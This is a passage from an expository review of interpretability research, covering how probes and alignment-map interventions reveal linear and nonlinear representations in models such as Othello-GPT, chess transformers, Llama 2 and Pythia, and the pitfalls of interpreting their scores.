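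An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, giving 3⁶⁴ combinations. Encoding each square separately takes only 64 × 2 = 128 numbers, which fit easily into Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions. This loses no information because the moves determine the board completely.

### From artificial sequences to text

Evidence from language models is more mixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions came to match the distribution, and its activations for different means lay along a curve. Linear probes could distinguish nine means ranging from 300 to 700 with up to 99% accuracy, but a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked poorly further along the curve. Steering in a straight line from the activations for 300 to those for 700 produced midpoint predictions that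 were centred on 500 but much too spread out.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that globally linear representations are often inadequate. That is true for the mean, but, as with the weekdays, a linear code for the probability of each number could produce the same results. With such a code, the activations would follow a curve as the mean rises, because the probability of 500, for example, rises and then falls. The midpoint of the straight line would represent an even mixture of the two distributions, with a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224 instead of 100. The curve is therefore not evidence against such a code, though the experiment doesn't show that Llama uses one.

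In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) put a known hidden state into ordinary prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea steered it at each token along one of eight unrelated directions, which followed one another in a ring. A small transformer trained on this text only partly encoded the ideal observer's beliefs, and a linear probe for them reached an R² of 0.49. A probe on a control model, whose training text jumped between the eight directions in no particular order, reached 0.41. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction rather than from knowing which one is likely to follow. The average activations for the eight states contained a ring in the right order. This order fitted better than any of the other 2,519, but the ring explained only 38% of the variance in those averages.

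### Chess, mazes and places

Chess is a harder test than Othello with random moves, because the chess games come from people. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained transformers to predict 16 million online games one character at a time. Linear probes with separate weights for White's and Black's turns identified the contents of a square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. The probes therefore got about one square wrong every four boards, and if the errors were independent, they would get the whole board right only 77% of the time.

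The chess model uses this board to choose its moves. Karvonen subtracted the vector for a piece that the model was about to move, then checked the model's moves against a board without that piece. The share of moves that were legal on that board rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edit also blurred the model's encoding of nearby pieces, so the squares are not encoded fully separately. Another direction encoded the players' skill, which is not part of the board state. Adding it raised the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The model could evidently play better, but it had been predicting the moves of weak players.

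In mazes, the form of the code depended on how the model encoded the order of tokens. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers that differed in this respect to find paths through small mazes, given as lists of connected cells. One stored each connection along a single direction. The other used two features, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. Spies and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier researchers had failed to edit mazes with linear probes, because a probe's direction for one connection would also disturb the shared feature. The models could handle mazes with more connections than any in training if the researchers activated the extra features directly, but failed when the same connections were listed in the input, so, as with the taxis, the failure didn't mean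 that the model couldn't represent the maze.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of real places from the activations of Llama 2, which had learned about them only from text. Beckmann and colleagues found similar coordinates in the taxi model. Weighted sums of the components of an intersection's direction predicted its latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988 for intersections left out of the fit. But an untrained network already reached about 0.5, perhaps because routes to neighbouring intersections often start from the same places. Such probes therefore need careful baselines. The team did not show that the model uses the coordinates, and coordinates alone don't determine which places a street connects.

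### Local moves and global rules

A model can also learn every transition in its training data without learning the rule behind them. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states with rules such as "right" always undoing "left". They left out 10% of the transitions for one action, all of which could be inferred from the remaining transitions and the rule. If "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, for example, then "right" must lead from 1 back to 2. Models that received every intermediate state learned the training transitions but got under 1% of the missing ones right. Models trained on the same paths with the intermediate states hidden from the input got an average of 96% of the missing transitions right across three kinds of rule.

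Detkov and Thomson measured these models' predictions but did not probe the models for the rules. They suggest that hiding the states forces a model to use the result of one action as the starting point for the next, which requires a single code for each state, whichever path led to it. Othello-GPT and the taxi models also receive moves without the states between them, which may have helped them learn a consistent code for the board or the position. But hiding the states can't be enough, because the models trained on shortest paths also received only moves and still learned poor maps. The number and variety of routes probably matter too.

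## What does a successful probe show?

Much of the evidence for linear encoding consists of probe scores, such as the 99% for Othello boards. But a linear probe also scored 91% on a taxi model whose internal map was poor. A score depends on the probe and the test data as well as the activations, so it means little unless we know how well the same probe would do if the network had learned nothing about the feature.

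### An unlimited probe can recover anything

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) showed that a probe able to compute any function would reveal nothing about what a network has learned. The argument uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let S be a sentence, R the activations it produces, and T a property such as each word's part of speech. The network computes R from S, and computation can't add information about T, so the mutual information I(T; R) can't be larger than I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, an unlimited probe can also recover S from R, so I(T; R) can't be smaller either. The activations then contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does, even if the network is untrained.

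Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share their activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved this for standard transformer language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For two different prompts, the squared distance between their final activations is a very smooth function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights, and the team constructed weights for which it isn't zero. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability 1, and gradient descent preserves this. The proof requires smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, but the team also made billions of comparisons in six real language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

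An untrained copy of Othello-GPT almost certainly keeps the whole list of moves in its activation. The moves determine the board, so a probe with unlimited size and training data could read every square from that activation without error. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes got over a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained model only because their size and training data were limited.

Pimentel and colleagues still recommend using the most accurate probe available, because every probe underestimates the mutual information and the best one underestimates it least. But when they compared BERT, a transformer from 2018, with word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence, their estimate of the information about parts of speech was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages. BERT's activations can't actually contain less of this information than the word vectors do. They attribute the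 lower estimates to the difficulty of learning to extract the information from a finite number of examples. Even these powerful probes were therefore partly measuring how easy the information was to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a definition that fits. It restricts the reader to a family V of predictors, for example those that compute weighted sums and convert them to probabilities. A predictor's loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest loss that any predictor in V reaches without any input, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest it reaches when it receives X. The usable information is the difference:

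I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every function, the usable information is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, the usable information equals the variance of Y times the R² of a linear regression. The R² of a linear probe is therefore a measure of usable information.

Computation can increase usable information but not mutual information. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader with limited computing power can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message.

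The colour of an Othello disc is a smaller example. It is the product of the disc's owner r and the player to move p, and no weighted sum of r and p can detect it. Suppose an activation contains r and p, and all four combinations of their values are equally common. The table gives the usable information in bits.

| Activation contains | Reader | About the owner | About the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
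| r and p | any function | 1 | 1 |
| r and p | weighted sums | 1 | 0 |
| r, p and r·p | weighted sums | 1 | 1 |

If a later layer computes r·p and writes it along its own direction, it creates one bit of usable information for linear readers.

The definition doesn't tell researchers which family to choose. Weighted sums are the natural choice for finding out what a network encodes linearly, because every neuron and attention head starts by computing them. A probe with one hidden layer is a better match for finding out what the next feed-forward block could extract. A linear and a nonlinear probe can therefore both be right when they give different scores for the same activation.

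### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe with many weights might learn a task from its training examples without much help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define

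selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on parts of speech, with 45 possible labels, in ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. The figures are percentages.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

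The large nonlinear probe scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but is much better at memorising, so its small advantage is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, so restricting a probe to weighted sums doesn't guarantee that its success comes from the network.

Selectivity is hard to interpret because it depends on the activation as well as the probe. The probe has to recognise a word from its activation before it can memorise the word's label. ELMo's second layer gives slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), and Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because the first layer makes words easier to recognise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.5% accuracy on random labels. That would make it the least selective of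 the probes compared, although other tests indicated that it learned the least by itself. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

High selectivity doesn't show that the network worked out the property being probed. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a selective part-of-speech probe could succeed mainly because the activation still identifies the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to show that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong if "encodes" means that the network worked the property out.

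Researchers can adapt control labels to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising an activation's position. One control shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for a LLaMA model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

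Othello games rarely repeat, so they have nothing like a word that could be given a random label. The usual control is an untrained network, but published results for it disagree. Li and colleagues' linear probes classified 71% to 73% of squares correctly using an untrained network, whereas Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37%. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time, so the lower figures probably reflect a problem with the control. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, because probes of the trained network also beat the higher figures.

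### How much effort did the probe need?

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they repeat this with ever more data. If there are K possible labels and the first block contains t₁ of them, the total length in bits is

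L = t₁·log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label), summed over all later labels

where each probability comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. For example, take 1,000 yes-or-no labels, with a first block of 100. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 after training on that block, the remaining 900 labels cost 0.074 bits each, for a total of 167 bits. If it guesses until it has had 500 examples and only then reaches 0.95, the total is 537 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate.

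In ELMo, this measure separated real parts of speech from random labels at every layer, even where accuracy pointed the wrong way.

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Code, real labels (kilobits) | Code, random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

A different code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. It also removed neurons the probe didn't need. At layer 1, the probe for real labels kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random labels kept 272 and 260.

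Code length also distinguishes trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones. The probe's accuracy at predicting parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code became about 50% longer. The random weights had kept the information but made it harder for the probe to extract.

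The measure still describes a newly trained probe. A network's later layers learned together with the code they read, from far more examples than any probe receives, so they may easily use a code that is hard for a probe to learn.

### When linear and nonlinear probes disagree

If a linear probe does well on new data and clearly beats suitable controls, a later neuron could read the feature with one weighted sum, at least on similar inputs. The feature need not lie along a single direction, as the curved encoding of character counts shows. The probe may also rely on another property that correlates with the feature in the data.

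When a linear probe fails but a nonlinear probe succeeds, the failure is harder to interpret. The obvious explanation is that the model encodes the feature nonlinearly. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer encoded truth in the length of its activations before normalisation, which a nonlinear probe could use but a linear probe could not.

The labels may also be wrong, as they were in Othello. Lee and colleagues observe that one might naively have taken the poor scores for "black" and "white" as evidence of a nonlinear representation. That conclusion would have been correct for the colour of a disc but not for the board, which the network encodes linearly in terms of "mine" and "yours". One useful check is to split the data by a variable that might interact with the feature, as Nanda did with the player to move, and fit a separate linear probe to each part. This check works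 only for variables that researchers think of, so they can never be sure that no better labels exist.

Finally, the nonlinear probe may compute the board state itself. If an activation contained only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could replay the game. But the first layer's attention can already bring all the moves together, and later layers can't add any information about the game beyond those moves. A probe that replayed the game should therefore do about equally well at every layer. Instead, the error rate of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, and it was far higher on the untrained network. Othello-GPT must therefore have done most of the computation.

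A probe may have to do a little or a lot of computation to recover a feature from a network's activations. For the colours in Othello-GPT, the probe had to combine two linearly encoded variables. Working out from the moves which discs had flipped would have required much more computation. No single nonlinear probe can show where the network's computation ends, so the most informative report would give the scores of several probes of increasing power.

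When both kinds of probe fail, the information is almost certainly still present, according to Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem. The probe may have the wrong form. For example, only a probe that removed one token at a time could read Csordás and colleagues' length code. Failure also doesn't show that an activation has no effect on the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), replacing the objects' activations in the middle layers of vision transformers that count objects changed their answers, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

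### Scoring a probe between a floor and a ceiling

Controls test whether the probe learned the task by itself, but the input may also give the answer away. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes comparing each score with two others. The floor is the best score from a chosen set of simple inputs, without the network's activations. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

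U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the simple inputs include, for each square separately, whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how many moves ago. They describe the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of range recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, black/white/empty | 0.745 | 0.80 | −30% |
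| nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.892 | 0.80 | 45% |
| linear, mine/theirs/empty | 0.986 | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white thus does worse than a method that ignores flips. This comparison is slightly unfair because the floor comes from a nonlinear method. With a linear floor of 0.76, the share rises from −30% to −7%. *Conditional probing* (2021) introduced a fairer test, which gives one probe the simple inputs and another the simple inputs plus the activations. Adding the activations changed a linear probe's accuracy from 76.8% to 76.7% for black and white, and from 80.8% to 98.9% for mine and theirs. In both comparisons, linear probes recover the effect of flips only with the relative labels.

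The result depends on the floor. If the simple inputs contain only the move number and the square's position, the floor falls to 0.62, and the same linear probe for black and white appears to recover 33% of the range. Pranjal Garg therefore recommends that researchers choose the comparison before looking at the scores, and report several floors if none is clearly right.

The nonlinear probe's accuracy of 89.2% is well below the 98% that Li and colleagues first reported for the same network. The main reason is probably that it had less training data. Pranjal Garg trained each square's probe on about 4,700 positions and treats the accuracies as lower bounds. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games available, and even their linear probes needed about 100,000 training samples to converge.

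The small training set hardly affected the linear probes, whose accuracies are close to the published 75% and 99.6%. A nonlinear probe for mine and theirs also reached 98.5%. The shortage of data hurt the nonlinear probe for black and white, which had to learn to combine the disc's owner with the player to move. Code length measures how hard such a combination is to learn. With the published accuracy of 98.3% and the same floor, this probe would recover about 91% of the range instead of 45%, though more data might also raise the floor. The 45% therefore reflects the small training set more than Othello-GPT.

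The ceiling matters when the input doesn't fully determine the feature. Pranjal Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The correct weight for each study depends partly on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the network has to infer. A probe for the total weight had an R² of 0.64 on familiar data but only 0.40 on data that made this variation harder to infer. The drop came from the data rather than a worse representation, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling on the familiar data and 82% on the harder data.

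### Geography and truth

Pranjal Garg also re-scored probes from well-known studies of Llama 2. For Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 probes of the latitude and longitude of places, Garg computed the floor from short sequences of letters in each place's name. For Marks and Tegmark's 2023 probes of whether a statement is true, Garg computed the floor from the statement's wording. The table gives R² for places and accuracy for truth, both for the 70-billion-parameter model.

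| Feature | Floor | Probe score | Share of range recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| places in the world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| truth: trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| truth: trained on cities, tested on negated translations | 0.50 | 0.99 | 98% |

The spelling of a place's name predicts a surprising amount about where the place is, presumably because names reflect the language of a region. The probes still recover most of what spelling does not predict, which supports the claim that Llama 2 encodes where places are on a map of the world or the US. The New York result does not support a similar claim about the city, because some names there include a borough or a street number and the largest model's score is within the margin of error of the floor.

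The results for truth depend on how researchers test the probe. Within a single set of statements that compare two numbers, wording alone predicts the truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score on such a set shows very little. Testing the probe on a different kind of statement from the one it was trained on gives much better evidence, because wording alone then does no better than chance. But a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another, and tested on statements that one is smaller, was right only 7% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the largest model. A probe that had learned to recognise whether the first number is larger would fail this way, because a larger first number makes the first kind of statement true and the second kind false. A probe trained on one kind of statement can therefore find a direction that matches truth only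 for that kind.

A similar comparison weakens claims that Llama 2 represents its user's attributes. The wording of conversations with simulated users predicted the users' age, gender, education and social status with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 94% to 98% for the published probes. Language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether Llama 2 encodes the attributes or only the wording.

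These floors measure what a simple method can learn from the probe's own training examples, not how much information the text contains. A place name identifies the place, so a reader who knew enough geography could give its coordinates. A score above the floor suggests that the language model contributed knowledge or computation, but a better simple method could raise the floor and shrink the difference. The percentages for the published language-model probes are also approximate because the ceiling is simply set to 1, the highest possible score.

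### Information that is present but unused

Even a score far above the floor doesn't show that the network uses the feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features a probe relies on with those that most affect a model's true-or-false answers. Changing features that affected only the probe altered its output but not the model's behaviour.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) provides an especially clear example. Its prompts give one key a value, such as "apple", and later give another key a different value, such as "banana", with hundreds of filler tokens after each. The prompt then asks for the first key's value. With 256 filler tokens after each value, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, often answered incorrectly. On those trials, a linear probe of the final-layer activation recovered the correct value 74% of the time,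 compared with about 2% by chance.

The unembedding reads the same activation as the probe and also computes weighted sums. Some set of weights could therefore have produced the correct answer most of the time, but the model's own weights gave another word a higher score. The fact that the answer was linearly readable didn't guarantee that the model would use it, even when the next step was a linear readout.

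The probe result doesn't quite establish Karim and colleagues' conclusion that the model had computed the correct value but failed to send it to the output. The prompt states both values, so the activation may contain traces of both words and their order, and the probe may have learned from its training labels to choose the earlier one. In a related test with 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the correct pair near the question raised correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model could evidently answer when the evidence was nearby, but the repetition supplied that evidence again, so the test doesn't show what the model had done with the original pair.

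## Can interventions identify the encoding a model uses?

A probe can recover a feature that a model never uses, so researchers also test encodings by intervention. In the Othello experiments, researchers used a probe to find the direction to edit, and used the model's outputs only to test the edit. Without a probe to locate the variable, researchers can train the edit on the outputs instead. This can find variables that linear probes miss, but a flexible edit may learn to produce the predicted outputs mostly by itself, with little use of the model's own computation.

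### Swapping one variable between two inputs

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the standard method for training such edits, distributed alignment search. It has four steps:

1. Choose an algorithm that solves the task, with named intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer and an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates. Assign some of these coordinates to each variable.
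3. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. In the base's new coordinates, replace those for one variable with the source's, convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. Gradient descent adjusts φ until they agree as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on new pairs of inputs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The original method allows only rotations as alignment maps, so each variable has to occupy a flat subspace. It also requires a manual search for the right number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that learns this number during training.

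A small equality task shows how a swap works. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, psychologists use such tasks to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. One algorithm first checks each pair. It sets p to +1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and sets q the same way for the second pair. It then answers "yes" if p = q.

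Suppose two neurons in a network have activations p − q and p + q, and the later layers output "yes" if the second activation is larger than the first in absolute value.

| Input | p | q | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base: A A B B | +1 | +1 | (0, 2) | yes |
| source: C D E F | −1 | −1 | (0, −2) | yes |
| base with the source's p | −1 | +1 | (−2, 0) | no |

Under the algorithm, copying p from the source to the base should change the answer to "no". Copying a single neuron doesn't do this. The first neuron is 0 for both inputs, so copying it changes nothing, and copying the second gives (0, −2), for which the answer is still "yes". But rotating the activation by 45° gives coordinates proportional to p and q. Copying the coordinate for p and rotating back gives (−2, 0), and the network answers "no". The test is demanding because the network answers "yes" to both original inputs.

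In the original experiments, the method found perfect alignments for variables of this kind and for lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"). But the entailment representation could be broken down into representations of the individual words, while the equality representation could not. A perfect alignment therefore doesn't guarantee that the network encodes the variable as a single unit.

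The search can also fail, as it did when *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carry in four-digit addition in two versions of a language model. On new problems, the swaps produced exactly the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The models may still compute a carry but encode it nonlinearly or in a different place. An obvious next step is to allow nonlinear alignment maps.

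### Why unrestricted maps prove too much

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
- No two inputs have the same activation at any layer.
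- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues supports the second for standard transformers. The third seems to hold in practice for language models, although Sutter and colleagues note that it can fail in principle.

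The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one variable at one layer. Let φ map the activation for input number i to the coordinates (i, i), where the first coordinate stands for the variable and the second for everything else. Swapping the variable from source j into a different base i gives (j, i). No input produces this pair, so we can let φ⁻¹ send it to any unused activation from which the later layers produce the algorithm's answer for that swap. Each answer has uncountably many such activations and there are only countably many pairs, so we can do this for every pair, and every swap succeeds.

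The map in this proof is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only needs to be able to produce each possible output from some activation. An unlimited alignment map can carry out any algorithm, much as an unlimited probe can recover any property of the input.

Geiger and colleagues describe a less extreme example. Suppose a circuit for the equality task stores p and the final answer, a = p·q, but not q, and then outputs a. Since p² = 1, p·a = q, so a map φ that multiplies the two stored numbers recovers q. If we swap p in the new coordinates and keep q, φ⁻¹ changes the stored answer to match. Every swap then fits the algorithm that compares p with q, although the circuit only copies an answer it has already computed. No linear map makes all these swaps succeed, for the same reason that no weighted sum of a disc's owner and the player to move gives the disc's colour.

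### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem doesn't establish whether training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tested this with reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They first trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on an equality task like the one above. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the two variables are harder to find there. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly at every layer. On an untrained copy of the network, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

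They then used four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to answer "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes, even though these models can't do the task. The two smallest models can't do it even after training.

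The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, but its proof suggests how they can get perfect scores. Swapping in a variable's value from the same input changes nothing, so no map can correct the model's ordinary answers. Swapping in a value from a different input can create an activation that the model never produces by itself, and training can find a map for which that activation leads to the predicted answer.

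Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. The largest model began to solve the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start, while maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithms were known. They used two equivalent formulas with different intermediate steps, "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)". They trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first formula in particular neurons, and another to do the same for the second. At the layer with these neurons, linear maps scored perfectly for the formula each network had learned, but about 75% for the other formula in the first network and about 65% in the second.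 Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly for both formulas in both networks, so their scores could not be used to tell which formula a network had learned.

This is the clearest evidence that flexible maps can't tell algorithms apart. It is weaker evidence in favour of linear maps, because the training had put each variable in its own neurons, where a linear map could easily find it. Linear maps might not have identified the right algorithm if the networks had encoded its variables nonlinearly.

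### Does the map work on new inputs?

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The map in the proof has to contain an answer for every pair of inputs, which Sutter and colleagues call an extreme form of overfitting. They also tested an algorithm for the equality task whose variable is a copy of the first object, and all types of map scored only about 50%. A nonlinear map trained on 1,000 swaps for this algorithm scored over 99% on those swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million swaps did not exceed 55% even on its training data.

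In the main Pythia experiment, however, the maps worked on new sentences, although the names in them had also appeared in the maps' training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, even a nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps fairly well. The trained model evidently encodes who the giver is in a form that carries over to new names, while the map for the untrained model depended on the particular names it had been trained on. Testing on new names can therefore distinguish a real variable from an artefact of the map, but not a linear encoding from a nonlinear one, because both kinds of map worked on the trained model.

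The fall in the map's complexity during training may be some evidence about the encoding. If an untrained model needs a map with several layers and a trained one needs only a rotation, training has made the variable much easier to edit. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Researchers who use probes face the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and haven't agreed on how to resolve it either. Still, comparing trained and untrained networks with the same type of map seems a reasonable way to measure what training has added.

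Geiger and colleagues give a more philosophical reply, defining implementation relative to a class of allowed maps. They accept that with no restrictions on the maps, every network implements every algorithm that fits it. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised similar objections to simple theories of computation decades ago. Geiger and colleagues still count such cases as implementation, because the map would in principle let someone control the network completely through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that such an implementation may explain very little.

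Researchers usually want to explain more than the behaviour they have already observed. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces because they recognise sameness in general, they should also solve it with arrows. If they fail, the proposed variable represented something narrower than general sameness. Geiger and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs or after further learning. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables located with linear maps to help predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

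They also argue that the maps in the theorem are hard to learn, and say that reversible networks with several layers failed to learn them. Those networks did fail for the algorithm that copies the first object, but Sutter and colleagues' maps scored almost perfectly for the others. The requirement that a map predict new behaviour is the stronger part of the reply, and the name experiment supports it. However, this requirement doesn't settle which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to differ between kinds of system and task, and the requirement gives no reason to prefer either of two maps that predict new behaviour equally well.

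### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting alignment maps to linear functions rules out lookup tables but doesn't guarantee a correct result. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms can be matched to one network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a specific way a linear map can find a variable that the model doesn't use.

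They imagine adding to a language model a neuron that encodes whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. No later layer reads this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. To add numbers to their example, let the first coordinate be this neuron's activation, which is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let the second coordinate control the verb, so that the model continues with "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so we can give them the activations (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5).

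Suppose a researcher proposes the absurd algorithm that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The activation for "woman" minus the one for "man" is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Swapping the diagonal coordinate from "woman" into "man" therefore gives (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". The opposite swap gives (0, −1.5), and the model continues with "is". Both swaps fit the algorithm, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. They fit because the diagonal combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

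They prove that an invertible linear map can always do this under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs by the feature, another must control the output, and the inputs in each class must lie close enough together compared with their distance from the boundary where the output changes. The two directions can even be at right angles. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

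Real models have suitable directions too. In Pythia-1B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used rotations followed by a linear map of just two coordinates to make the subject's gender control whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb. This clearly isn't a real feature, because the model doesn't follow that rule without the intervention.

The carry in addition is a more worrying case, because it's a plausible variable. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit sums, but rotations failed to find the carry in it. A successful swap would copy "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 and change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well with the slightly more flexible maps, so by the usual criterion researchers would have concluded that they had found the carry.

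Two checks suggest otherwise. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups, but moving from one group to the other didn't change the answer because both lay in a region where it stayed the same. Moving in a different direction changed the answer by 10. When they repeated this with a real feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, each group lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

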